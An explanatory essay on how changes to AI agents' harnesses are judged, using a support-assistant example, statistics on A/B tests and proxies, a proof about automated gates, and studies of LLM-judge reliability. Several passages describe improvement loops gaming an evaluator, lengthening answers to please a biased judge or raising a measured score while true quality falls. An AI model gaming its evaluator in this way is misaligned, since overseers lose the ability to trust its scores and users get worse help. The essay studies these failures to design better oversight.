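# Human judgement as the evaluator of changes to AI agents

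## Changes to agents and the verdicts that decide them

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it act, for example by reading files, calling other programs, searching a database or replying to a customer. Engineers call that software the harness. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026), an article on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, a very wide definition, as the article acknowledges, because the harness includes everything except the model. In practice, the harness consists of the prompts (standing instructions the model receives with each task), the tools, any stored skills or memory, the rules that determine where each request goes, and the control code that decides, for example, when the agent may stop.

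The same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a framework paper from Google, describes evaluations in which a model's typical failures depended on the design of the harness rather than the model family. These failures included quitting before testing its work and repeating a command that had already failed. The cost of each solved task could differ by a factor of ten. So there is a lot to gain from tuning the harness, which until recently people did entirely by hand.

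Programs now do much of the work of changing AI agents. A change here means a specific edit to an agent's harness or to its weights (the numbers inside the model that training sets), stored as a version that someone can compare with the one before. An agent that edits some code and reruns a test until it passes has not changed in this sense, because the next task starts with the same agent. If it adds a tool or records a new skill, later tasks run through a different system, and the essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the start of self-improvement at this point. An improvement loop is a repeated cycle of proposing a change, evaluating it, and then activating or discarding it. *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (Weng, 2026), a survey of the field, traces how the thing being revised has grown: first the wording of prompts, then the whole context that a model receives, then workflows,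 then the harness code, and recently the code of the optimiser itself.

### One turn of a loop

The running example is an imaginary company whose support assistant answers customers' questions about orders, refunds and accounts.

A turn begins with the agent's traces, which record every message, every tool call, and how the conversation ended. For example, a program might read a few thousand traces and find that customers keep asking for things the assistant has already told them late in a long reply. The program then drafts a one-line edit to the prompt, telling the assistant to keep its answers short and give detail only when the customer asks for it. The person or program that drafts a change is called the proposer. The draft becomes a new version, and the old version stays live.

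Next an evaluator compares the two versions. The evaluator may be a test suite, a metric, a person, or an LLM judge, which is a language model set to grade another model's output. Its verdict is better, worse or undecided. The verdict is used at the gate, the point that a change must pass before it can go live. If the short-answer edit passes, the next step is activation, which puts the new prompt into use in the live assistant. Otherwise the company discards the edit and, ideally, keeps a record of the attempt. If trouble appears after activation, a rollback restores the previous live version.

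Shah and Kathrotia warn against proposing a change from a single failure, because one bad run mixes random slips with real faults in the harness, and a proposer that studies only that run tends to add rules against problems that never recur. They also cite experiments in which an optimiser that saw only scores got stuck near its starting point, while one that could search the raw traces found recurring faults across dozens of runs.

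In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents as proposers 105 times over five benchmarks and found a strong bias towards editing prompts rather than restructuring the agent. The short-answer edit is typical in that respect. Ursekar and colleagues also note that agents mix fixed logic with the partly random output of a model, so two runs of an identical agent can score differently, which makes changes harder to evaluate. One way to measure this variation is to run a null change, an edit meant to have no effect, and see how far the score moves.

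### When a cheap score can decide

The clearest example of an easy case is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. Its agent edits one file, the script that trains a small language model, and may not touch the data preparation or the evaluation. The agent is revising a training script rather than an agent, but the loop is the same. Every version trains for exactly five minutes and is then judged only on validation bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. Lower is better. Garry's List explains that this measure does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, so the agent can change the architecture and still get a fair comparison.

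That allows about twelve experiments an hour. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy let the agent run for two days, in which it made 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. According to the same report, those 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. The speedup is more reassuring than the number of improvements, because it suggests that the changes are useful beyond the five-minute test used to select them. Only one experiment in 35 produced an improvement, so it would make little sense to have a person review the other 680.

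*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents proper by having a model revise the harness it runs in. The model could edit only declared parts of one configuration file, such as instructions, tools, verification guidance and runtime limits. The evaluation system first grouped failed runs by what the benchmark's checker had rejected and what the agent had done to cause the rejection. The model then proposed several small edits, each aimed at one group. For one model, MiniMax M2.5, the surviving edits included an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible, and a message that interrupts the agent after 50 tool messages and tells it to stop repeating itself.

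What decided was the count of passed tasks. Zhang and colleagues split the tasks into a held-in set, whose traces fed the proposals, and a held-out set, whose traces the proposer never saw. Write Δin and Δho for the change in the number of passed tasks on each. An edit got through the gate only if

Δin ≥ 0, Δho ≥ 0, and max(Δin, Δho) > 0,

that is, if it gained on at least one set and lost on neither. They tried three models on three benchmarks, and pass rates rose on both sets in all nine combinations. MiniMax M2.5 went from 42.2% to 53.9% on Terminal-Bench-2.0, a collection of command-line tasks.

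These results call for a little caution. Every round used the held-out tasks to choose edits, so the final held-out score is no longer an untouched test. The samples are also small. MiniMax's most striking gain, from 40.5% to 61.9% on the held-out part of Terminal-Bench, was an increase from 17 to 26 successes in 42 attempts. Since the rule requires only one extra pass, a useless edit could be accepted by chance, though Zhang and colleagues repeated the runs to make that less likely. They say that changes with higher stakes would need a stronger gate.

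Still, the verdicts in both projects are about as good as automated verdicts get. The score arrives quickly, means the same thing to everyone and measures something close to what the engineers want, and the proposer has no permission to edit it. Weng finds the same conditions behind the successes of evolutionary search, which breeds and selects candidate programs, in matrix multiplication, code for graphics chips, programming contests and data-centre scheduling. She says these methods struggle where evaluation is slow, ambiguous or based mostly on rules of thumb.

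### Slow, subjective and easily gamed

The support assistant's edit looks simpler than anything in Self-Harness. It is one line of English. But it is much harder to judge.

The company presumably wants customers to stay. Retention figures will show whether shorter answers help, but only some months later, when the assistant will have gone through many other changes and the company may have raised its prices. In this slow setting, a good measure exists but comes too late to steer the loop, and by then it is hard to tell which change moved it. The company could use a faster stand-in, such as the share of conversations that end without a follow-up question, but that share also includes customers who gave up in disgust. Weng describes the same problem in coding agents, which often complete the task at hand, while training seldom captures how hard their code will be to maintain, migrate or debug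 later.

Two answers with the same facts can differ in tone, so that one leaves a customer feeling helped and the other leaves them feeling brushed off. Tone belongs to the subjective setting, where the only thing to measure, now or later, is what suitable people think. The best available standard is a reference judgement, the trusted verdict, usually from experts, used to check other evaluators. An LLM judge can grade tone in seconds, but how reliable its grades are depends on its verifier strength, which is how well its verdicts agree with the reference judgement, measured as a correlation from -1 to 1.

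Research quality also belongs to the subjective setting. Weng describes an experiment in which Trehan and Chopra gave language models four research ideas, chosen by human experts, to develop into papers. Only one idea became a paper. The recurring failures included experiments that ran properly, without crashing, but did not answer the right question.

The easily gamed setting can look like the easy case. Suppose the company uses an LLM judge that gives higher marks to longer answers. The judge produces precise scores quickly, but the short-answer edit will lose even if every customer would have preferred it. A loop repeats this error. If only changes that raise the score survive, the assistant's answers will get longer with each turn. This is gaming, which means raising an evaluator's score without improving what the score stands for. It can happen without anyone intending it, because the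 loop keeps whatever raises the score. Switching to a judge that rewards brevity doesn't help much, since the loop will then shorten answers until the assistant leaves out the deadline for a refund. Weng expects the same problem with any signal. A loop that optimises against unit tests may overfit to them, and one that optimises against a judge model may find tricks that work only on that judge.

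This edit falls under all three headings, but they are worth separating because a human reviewer contributes something different to each. On tone, a well-chosen reviewer's opinion is close to what the company wants to know. On retention, neither she nor the program has next spring's figures, so her verdict is a forecast, though perhaps a well-informed one. If the score is being gamed, she can notice what it leaves out, provided that long answers don't also impress her.

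As models get better at drafting changes, more of the difficulty moves to judging them. Anthropic ran nine AI agents in parallel on an alignment research problem and concluded that the bottleneck in such research is shifting from having and executing ideas to designing evaluations that the agents can optimise against without overfitting.

### Proposing, judging, activating

In Self-Harness, an edit that satisfies the acceptance rule goes straight into the next version of the harness, without anyone reviewing the verdict. Shah and Kathrotia list deployment as a separate stage after validation, but in the systems they survey it is mostly a matter of where a validated edit goes: into the default harness, into an archive for later rounds, or to a router that picks a harness for each task. Deploying edits automatically is reasonable on a benchmark, where the worst a bad version can do is waste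 some computing time.

Proposing, judging and activating a change to a live support assistant need to be kept separate, because only activation affects customers. A proposal is a draft, and a verdict is an opinion about the draft that has no effect until a person or some code acts on it. The company might hold back a prompt that everyone agrees is better until the holiday rush has passed, or until a lawyer has checked what the shorter answers omit. It might also try an edit that has no verdict yet on a small share of conversations in order to get one.

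People can take part at any of these points. A support manager could write the edit herself, or write instructions for a program that drafts the edits, as Karpathy did for autoresearch. A reviewer could read pairs of answers, one from the old prompt and one from the new, without knowing which is which. Someone in charge of releases could approve the switch. These jobs require different knowledge. The reviewer may be good at judging tone but not know what consumer law requires, and the person who approves the release may never have read an answer.

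*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a personal essay on this research, argues that a self-improving loop is exactly as trustworthy as its judge. That seems right when the verdict alone activates the change. If activation requires separate consent, the person giving it can still stop a change that was wrongly approved, but only if they review it before consenting.

There is fair agreement that the evaluator should sit outside the system it evaluates. Shah and Kathrotia want grading scripts and logs kept in read-only storage that the agent cannot reach. Weng would keep both the evaluator and the control of permissions outside the loop that revises the harness, with human review "at decision points that matter", though she considers how much of that oversight can be automated an open question. For the support assistant, the program can keep drafting edits overnight at little risk. People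 should then decide whether the shorter answers are better and whether customers should start getting them.

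## Theory: why an automated verdict can fail

Some tasks, such as sudoku puzzles, are much easier to check than to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He broke verifiability down into five properties: everyone agrees what a good solution is (objective truth), a solution can be checked in a few seconds (speed), many solutions can be checked at the same time (scalability), the result of the check closely matches the solution's real quality (low noise), and the check ranks solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them (continuous reward).

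Wei had model training in mind, but the list also suits improvement loops. Karpathy's autoresearch comes close to having all five properties, though each check takes five minutes. The short-answer edit to the support assistant does much worse, because its effect on retention is slow to check and its effect on tone has no objective truth to check against. A score that the loop can game fails on low noise, even if it comes out the same every time, because Wei defines low noise as a tight correlation with quality. A correlation that engineers measured on ordinary answers may not hold once a loop starts selecting answers for their score.

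People can make some tasks easier to verify by preparing an answer key for a maths competition, for example, or a thorough set of tests for a coding problem. Other claims simply take a long time to verify. Wei gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to evaluate.

### Waiting for the outcome

Suppose the support assistant resolves 60% of its cases with the old prompt, and the company hopes that shorter answers will raise this to 62%. The company runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns each incoming case the old or the new prompt. A short calculation gives the number of cases the test needs.

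Each case ends up either resolved or unresolved. If the true rate is p, the variance of one case is p(1−p), and the variance of the average over n cases is p(1−p)/n. The company wants to compare two such averages, and the variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its random error, is therefore

√(2p(1−p)/n).

By convention, experimenters accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference where there is none, which means ignoring any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. They also want an 80% chance of noticing a real gain, d. For that, d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the cut-off, or 2.8 in all. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives

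n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1−p)/d² ≈ 16p(1−p)/d²

cases for each prompt. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe the general version of this formula as a widely adopted rule of thumb.

With p = 0.6 and d = 0.02, the company needs 16 × 0.24/0.0004 = 9,600 cases per prompt, or 19,200 in total, which takes 96 days at 200 cases a day. Any delay in the outcome adds to that. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) uses a similar support agent as an example and counts a case as resolved only if the customer does not come back within seven days, which would add another week. Because the formula squares d, looking for a gain of one point instead of two would take four times as many cases, or 384 days.

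Even this is optimistic if the same customers keep coming back, since five cases from one person carry less information than five cases from five people. Zhou and colleagues give an example that measures the share of website sessions leading to a purchase or similar action. The standard formula gives a sample size of 1,440 sessions per version, while a formula that allows for repeat visits gives nearly 4,000. They also describe a real test that needed four weeks when the standard formula had predicted one.

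So the company can test three or four edits a year this way, while the proposer may draft that many in a night. About one in forty useless edits will still look like an improvement by chance.

The same arithmetic applies to benchmarks, although running both versions on the same tasks removes some of the noise. Zhang and colleagues had 42 held-out attempts per version in one of their Self-Harness comparisons. If those attempts were independent, the formula implies that the test could reliably detect only gains of about 31 points or more. Many published gains are no bigger than the variation between single runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports, from 60,000 runs of coding agents, that a score based on one run per task can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run is used.

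### Early proxies

If retention takes too long to measure, the company can look for a proxy, an earlier measure that predicts it. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several proxies into one prediction. They applied the method to a job training programme in California and found that employment in the first six quarters would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. Medical researchers similarly use tumour size as a proxy for mortality.

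A good proxy needs more than a correlation with the outcome. Athey and colleagues assume surrogacy, which means that once we know the proxy, knowing which treatment a person received tells us nothing more about the long-term outcome. The whole effect of the change has to show up in the proxy. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists this assumption alongside two others. One is that treatments were assigned at random, or in a way equivalent to random, and the other is that the link between proxy and outcome in the older data still holds in the new experiment.

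Suppose a new prompt produces shorter answers, and these make more customers give up. The share of conversations that end without a follow-up question then fails this test, because ending without one is a worse sign for retention under the new prompt than under the old one. That share can rise while retention falls, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects seldom point in opposite directions. At Netflix, for example, a decision made after two weeks would have matched one made after two months in 95% of 200 tests. This is encouraging, although two months isn't very long.

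The exceptions include changes to the quality of content. Facebook once turned off some of its quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month but less active after two years. An edit that might cut useful detail from an answer looks more like this case than like a typical Netflix test. Workshop participants also discussed proxies that fail because people start aiming at them. For example, activity after seven days may predict activity after sixty, but it may stop doing so if a team raises it by sending every user a notification on the seventh day.

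Schultzberg calculates how much waiting a proxy could save. The company needs to know whether past changes that raised its automated score also raised the resolution rate, and it can only learn this from changes for which it measured both. For illustration, he assumes a fairly strong link, in which effects on the score explain 60% of the variation in effects on resolution, and a gate that allows a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help. The gate can then release 14% of changes and reject 6% on the score alone, while the other 80% still need a live test.

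He also tried the method on real data from 183 headline tests by the website Upworthy. An LLM judge rated how informative each headline was, and the outcome was clicks. The judge's ratings were precise, but they explained only about 2% of the variation in clicks, so the gate sent every headline to a live test. Informative headlines aren't necessarily clickable, so a judge better matched to clicks might have done better.

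Such a gate also has to be rechecked over time. When it releases a change without a live test, nobody measures what the change did, so the score can become a worse predictor of outcomes without anyone noticing. Schultzberg recommends running live tests on a random fraction of the changes that the gate would have released without one.

### When competent people disagree

No later outcome can settle which of two replies has the better tone. Suppose ten experienced support agents compare two replies and seven prefer the shorter one. Any automated verdict will disagree with at least three of them. A better judge model can't change this, because the agents disagree with each other.

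For scores on a scale, a simple model gives the highest correlation an automated score can reach with human raters. Suppose each rater's score is the sum of a part that all raters share and a personal part that varies independently from rater to rater. If any two raters correlate at r, the shared part accounts for a fraction r of the variance, and an automated score that captured it perfectly would correlate at √r with a single rater. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.474 between people rating the quality of answers to cultural questions. On this model, even a perfect score would reach only about 0.69 with one rater, or 0.85 with the average of three. A verifier strength of 0.65 against single raters could therefore be nearly as good as possible on this task but mediocre on a task where raters agree closely.

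A judge's agreement with people is often expressed as a percentage of people's agreement with each other. The same calculation suggests that a judge at 100% of the human level could still improve, because two people's judgements each include a personal part, while an ideal score has none.

Averaging over more raters works well if the personal part of their ratings consists of slips and moods, but it can mislead if they want different things. Suppose new customers want a full explanation and regular customers want one line. On a five-point scale, new customers give the short answers 1 and regulars give them 5, while everyone gives the long answers 3. If the two groups are equally large, short and long answers both average 3 and the verdict is undecided, although the company could please more people by sending the short answers only to regulars. If 60% of customers are regulars, the short answers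 win by 3.4 to 3, and the other 40% get answers they dislike.

The way a company asks for ratings can hide disagreement even before it averages them. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out that raters often have to pick one option when they find several reasonable. A 50–50 result may mean that everyone finds both replies acceptable and picks one arbitrarily, or that half the raters would object to each. The paper suggests letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. In its experiment on toxic comments, with five commercial models as candidate judges, the usual selection method chose a judge that performed 34% worse than the one the paper's method chose. It is unclear how large the difference would be for tone, but the company should at least keep the individual ratings as well as the average.

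### When the judge has a bias

Grading more answers reduces the random noise in an evaluator's results but not its bias. Schultzberg gives an example in which a change raises the share of good answers by two points, to 65%. His automated judge correctly labels 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones. If it is equally accurate on both versions, the measured gain is 1.7 points, which is too small but in the right direction. If it correctly labels only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because they are short and it is biased towards long ones, the result is a measured loss of a quarter of a point.

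One way to catch this is to have trusted graders mark a small sample from each version and check whether the judge errs in the same way on both. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) turned this into a statistical test. A judge calibrated on one system remained accurate on average for several ordinary variants, and the test correctly flagged a deliberately unhelpful one. But the trusted grades came from GPT-5 rather than from people, so the result supports the statistical method more than it supports any claim about human judgement.

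### Why no automated gate is perfect

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, ask whether any fully automated gate could avoid all such mistakes. They treat an agent as a program with a true score that may be impossible to compute. The gate is another program that takes the current agent and a proposed replacement, and must always stop and answer either accept or reject. A gate is sound if it accepts only real improvements, and complete if it accepts every real improvement. Their Theorem 1 proves that no gate can be both sound and complete.

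The proof uses a simple true score. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and it scores 0 otherwise. Let the current agent, p, be a program that outputs 0, so its score is 0. Suppose a gate is both sound and complete. We can write a candidate, q, that runs the gate on the proposal to replace p with q, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects.

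Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in the way q does. The gate always finishes, so q does too.

If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p. The gate is then not sound, because it has accepted something that isn't an improvement. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p. The gate is then not complete, because it has rejected an improvement. One of these must happen, so the gate we supposed cannot exist.

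Some obvious repairs don't help. Moser and colleagues show that a gate that uses randomness also fails, even if it is allowed to be wrong with probability up to one third on any given proposal. Keeping the gate secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists. Asking only for a program that finds one improvement in a list of proposals whenever the list contains one doesn't help either.

Moser and colleagues say that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The new proof adds a concrete candidate, q, that defeats the gate. They call this candidate the formal counterpart of evaluator hacking, but the resemblance seems fairly loose. An edit that games a real evaluator scores well and works badly, whereas q would have worked well if the gate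 had rejected it, and nobody has much reason to propose such an edit. The theorem also guarantees only that every gate fails on some proposal, so a gate that failed once in a billion proposals would satisfy it.

### What a time limit restores, and what it misses

Real evaluations have time limits, and Theorem 3 shows that these restore the guarantees in a weaker form. Suppose the gate runs each candidate for at most T steps, counts an unfinished run as a failure, and considers a fixed number of proposals, each of which must also arrive within a time limit. It can then try them all and return the first that beats the current agent. This procedure always finishes, returns only a candidate that raises the measured score, and finds one if the list contains any. The trick with q no longer works, because a candidate that runs the gate needs more than T steps, so it times out and scores 0. *Self-Reference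 in Large Language Models* (2026) gets around Rice's theorem in much the same way, by judging only the behaviour that appears within a fixed period of simulation.

But these guarantees concern the measured score. Proposition 2 in Moser and colleagues describes a series of updates, each of which raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Every new version answers one more task quickly enough to count. In exchange, it gets one task wrong that the previous version answered correctly but too late. With ten tasks, the series looks like this:

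| Version | Correct in time (measured score) | Correct but too late | Wrong | Correct overall (true score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Any engineer would be suspicious if a perfect agent had a measured score of 0, but adding 90 tasks that every version answers in time fixes that part of the example. The measured score then rises from 90 to 95 while the true score falls from 100 to 95.

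In practice, this matters more than Theorem 1. It requires only a benefit that arrives after measurement stops, and can happen without self-reference or a proposer that is trying to cheat. The support assistant could drift this way if the company counted only cases resolved within a single conversation. Edits that resolved a few more cases immediately would pass, even if they spoiled the careful instructions that let other customers solve their problems the next day. Moser and colleagues suggest keeping the usual limit for speed and occasionally re-evaluating with a longer one. They leave open how fast the scores could diverge if the proposer adapted to that schedule.

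### Where this leaves human reviewers

Moser and colleagues note that a gate that consults a person is not a computable procedure in their sense, so their theorems don't apply to it. This is not evidence that people judge better. If some program could reproduce a reviewer's verdicts exactly, Theorem 1 would apply to her too. Being human also doesn't protect her from the drift in the table. If she reads the same conversations as the automated evaluator and stops at the same point, she will miss the same later benefits.

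A reviewer may do better than the gate if she has information that it lacks. She might know that a missing refund deadline leads to complaints a month later, or she might phone a few customers and ask. It takes experiments to find out how well reviewers use such knowledge.

The company can still choose which mistakes to risk, because the theorems rule out only a gate that is both sound and complete. It can get soundness alone by rejecting every change, or completeness alone by accepting every change. A more useful sound gate accepts a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement, as in the Gödel machine, a design for a self-rewriting program that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Such a gate still misses infinitely many real improvements.

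Nobody can prove that a friendlier tone will keep customers, but the company can still leave the current version live whenever the automated evidence is too weak to decide. Wrongly rejecting the short-answer edit leaves customers with the assistant they already have, while wrongly accepting it gives all of them a worse one. This default makes sense unless the current version is itself doing harm.

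## Measurements: how far automated verdicts match expert judgement

A company can measure how far to trust an automated evaluator by having it and a group of experts separately judge the same sample of changes, then comparing their verdicts. The result depends a good deal on how the company compares them.

### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose experts look at 100 proposed changes to the support assistant and call 40 of them good. An LLM judge accepts 30 of those 40 and 15 of the 60 bad ones.

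| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say good | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Experts say bad | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 100 |

The judge agrees with the experts on 75 of the 100 changes, so its accuracy is 75%. That is only 15 points better than a program that rejected every change without reading it, which would score 60%. If only 10 of the 100 changes were good, the same program would score 90%.

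For this reason Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, define verifier strength as the Matthews correlation. This is the ordinary correlation between two lists of verdicts, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Let a be the number of good changes accepted, b good changes rejected, c bad changes accepted and d bad changes rejected. Then

strength = (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)).

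In the example this is (30×45 − 10×15) / √(40×60×45×55) = 1,200/2,437, or 0.49. Perfect agreement gives 1, and verdicts unrelated to the experts' give roughly 0. If an evaluator always gives the same answer, the formula becomes 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

The company mostly wants to know what share of the accepted changes are good. Here the share is 30 out of 45, or 67%, but it depends as much on the proposer as on the judge. The judge accepts 75% of good changes and 25% of bad ones. If only 10 in 100 proposals are good, it accepts on average 7.5 good changes and 22.5 bad ones, so only 25% of the accepted changes are good. If good changes are as rare as in Karpathy's autoresearch run, where one experiment in 35 was an improvement, the share drops to 8%.

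Accuracy stays at 75% in all three cases. Strength falls from 0.49 to 0.33 and then to 0.19. That is the right direction, but it means that a strength measured on one proposer's changes may not hold for another's. Wang and Qi suggest labelling a balanced set of examples once and reusing it, which makes it convenient to check whether a judge has deteriorated. However, the judge in the example would have a strength of 0.50 on a balanced set, which is too high if nine in ten real proposals are bad.

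Even then the judge could be useful as a first filter. It would cut the proposals a human reviewer has to read from 100 to 30, but it would discard a quarter of the good ones.

### One judge, measured

Wang and Qi, of the software company Uniphore, tested a real LLM judge on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a simulated customer and edits records in a database. The agent attempted each of 20 airline tasks four times, which gave 80 conversations. The reference verdict came almost entirely from a program that checked whether the database ended up in the right state. The test was fairly easy for the judge, because each conversation had a right answer and no one had to assess tone.

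The judge's strength was 0.70. It passed 4 of the 42 failed conversations and rejected 8 of the 38 successful ones. All four wrong passes came from a single task, and all eight wrong rejections from two others. The 80 conversations therefore provide much less evidence than 80 separate tasks would, and the 95% interval for the judge's strength runs from 0.36 to 1.00. Repeating each task more often wouldn't narrow the interval much, because the judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same task.

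A second evaluator, which compared the agent's actions with a reference solution, had nearly the same strength, 0.67, but was more lenient. It passed 21% of the failed conversations, against 10% for the LLM judge, and rejected fewer of the successful ones. With so few tasks, this difference could be due to chance. Still, evaluators of equal strength can make different kinds of errors, with very different practical effects. A company that keeps the current version when in doubt has more reason to worry about wrong passes, and Wang and Qi advise setting a separate limit on them.

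To show with 95% confidence that a judge passes at most 5% of bad work, a company needs about 59 separate failed tasks, none of which the judge passes. A judge that passes 5% of bad work would still pass none of the 59 about one time in twenty, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05.

### A gate that always gave the same score

An evaluator can also become less effective without anyone noticing. Before Uniphore's platform fine-tunes a model on recorded conversations, an LLM judge scores the diversity of the training set from 0 to 1, and low-scoring sets are not used for training. The prompt told the judge to reward sets that covered many tasks and mark down sets in which a few tasks supplied most of the examples. Everyone had assumed this check worked because it always returned a score.

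Wang and Qi sent the judge training sets that differed only in how unevenly the examples were divided among tasks. With three tasks per set, the judge returned 0.250 in all 40 runs, whether the most common task supplied a third of the examples or five sixths of them. It also returned 0.250 after they deleted every mention of imbalance from the prompt. They call this silent gate collapse. They found it in 9 of the 37 configurations they tested, and none of the nine produced an error.

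All nine used the platform's production judge model, the smallest of three. Because 33 of the 37 configurations used that model, the count is weak evidence against it, but the two larger models did respond to imbalance when given identical inputs. The collapse also depended on details that are easy to overlook, such as the number of tasks per set. For one agent, the production judge failed with three tasks per set and worked with six. For another, it worked with three and failed with four, five and eight.

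The "delete the signal" test exposes the problem. An engineer takes the evaluator's real input, makes a copy without the property it is supposed to judge, and runs the evaluator on both versions the same number of times. If the scores are the same, the evaluator is not using the property. Wang and Qi needed 40 calls to the judge for this test, and they recommend repeating it whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes. The support company could test a tone judge by reducing a set of replies to their bare facts and checking whether the scores change. If they do, the judge responds to tone, but it might still prefer the wrong tone.

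They also recommend checking that the settings in each request take effect. Uniphore's gateway, for example, had been removing the required output format before forwarding requests.

Rewording the prompt fixed the diversity gate. The new version told the judge to give at most 0.10 if one task supplied more than half of the examples. The judge did so in 30 out of 30 runs, compared with none out of 30 with the old wording on the same inputs. Ordinary code could apply a numerical criterion like this without a judge, but it couldn't do the same for tone.

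### Do weaker evaluators choose worse changes?

Wang and Qi could not confirm that stronger evaluators pick better versions of an agent. They took the reference verdicts on a set of airline tasks and flipped each one with a fixed probability, which let them set the evaluator's strength exactly. The evaluator then picked one of eight versions of the agent. As its strength fell from 1 to about 0, the success rate of the version it picked fell to 6.7 percentage points below that of the version a perfect evaluator would have picked. The trend was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), and a second set of tasks, on retail, showed no trend.

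The main problem was that the eight versions were too similar. The one a perfect evaluator would have picked was only 6.9 points better than the average, so picking at random would not do much worse on average. Wang and Qi estimate that they would have needed about 220 test tasks instead of 20.

The experiment probably also understated the loss that weak evaluators cause. Random flips affect every version alike, so over many runs the better version still tends to score higher, and at a strength of 0.4 the loss was only 1.6 points. The real judge's errors clustered on particular tasks, where more runs don't cancel them out, so a real judge with a strength of 0.4 could cause a larger loss than a simulated one.

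There is no general minimum strength. In this experiment, the point at which losses began ranged from 0.41 to 0.56, depending on how many runs the evaluator averaged over. Wang and Qi propose that each company decide how large a loss it can tolerate, then find the lowest strength that keeps the loss within that limit, allowing for statistical uncertainty. Their rule for changes without human sign-off also requires a stored copy of the old version.

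### Code that passes its tests

Software has some of the best automated evaluators, because engineers can run tests on code. A project's maintainers also provide a good reference judgement, because they have to deal with the consequences of the changes they accept.

METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects (*Research Update*, 2025). The agent's code passed 38% of the time on tests that it could not see, written by the people who had originally done the work. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and found that none was fit to merge as it stood.

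Four of the 15 submissions had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one had a fault in its core function that the tests had missed. Apart from faults in core function, these problems were about as common in submissions that had passed as in those that had failed, so in this small sample the test results were almost useless for predicting them. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours. The agent had therefore done useful work, though it was less complete than the test results suggested.

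METR's researchers were not maintainers of those projects, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) addressed the first weakness. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code edits) that five AI models had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each edit.

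The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written edits that these projects had accepted years before, and they would have merged only 68% of them. METR used this figure to allow for the maintainers' own inconsistency. For example, if they would merge 34% of a model's edits, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. On average, the maintainers' merge rate was 35 percentage points below the automated pass rate before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterwards. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI-written edits that passed the tests.

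Some rejections were about style, but in others the edit broke other code or did not fix the issue. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. The models in the study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better even without it.

The main gain that the study's maintainers saw between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality. A gate that counted passed tests would have largely missed this improvement. It would also largely miss the benefit of an edit to a coding agent's harness that made the agent's code easier to maintain.

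### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

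In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, whose name was not in the problem description, so a solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description did not specify. For example, one problem's tests covered three bugs when its description covered only one.

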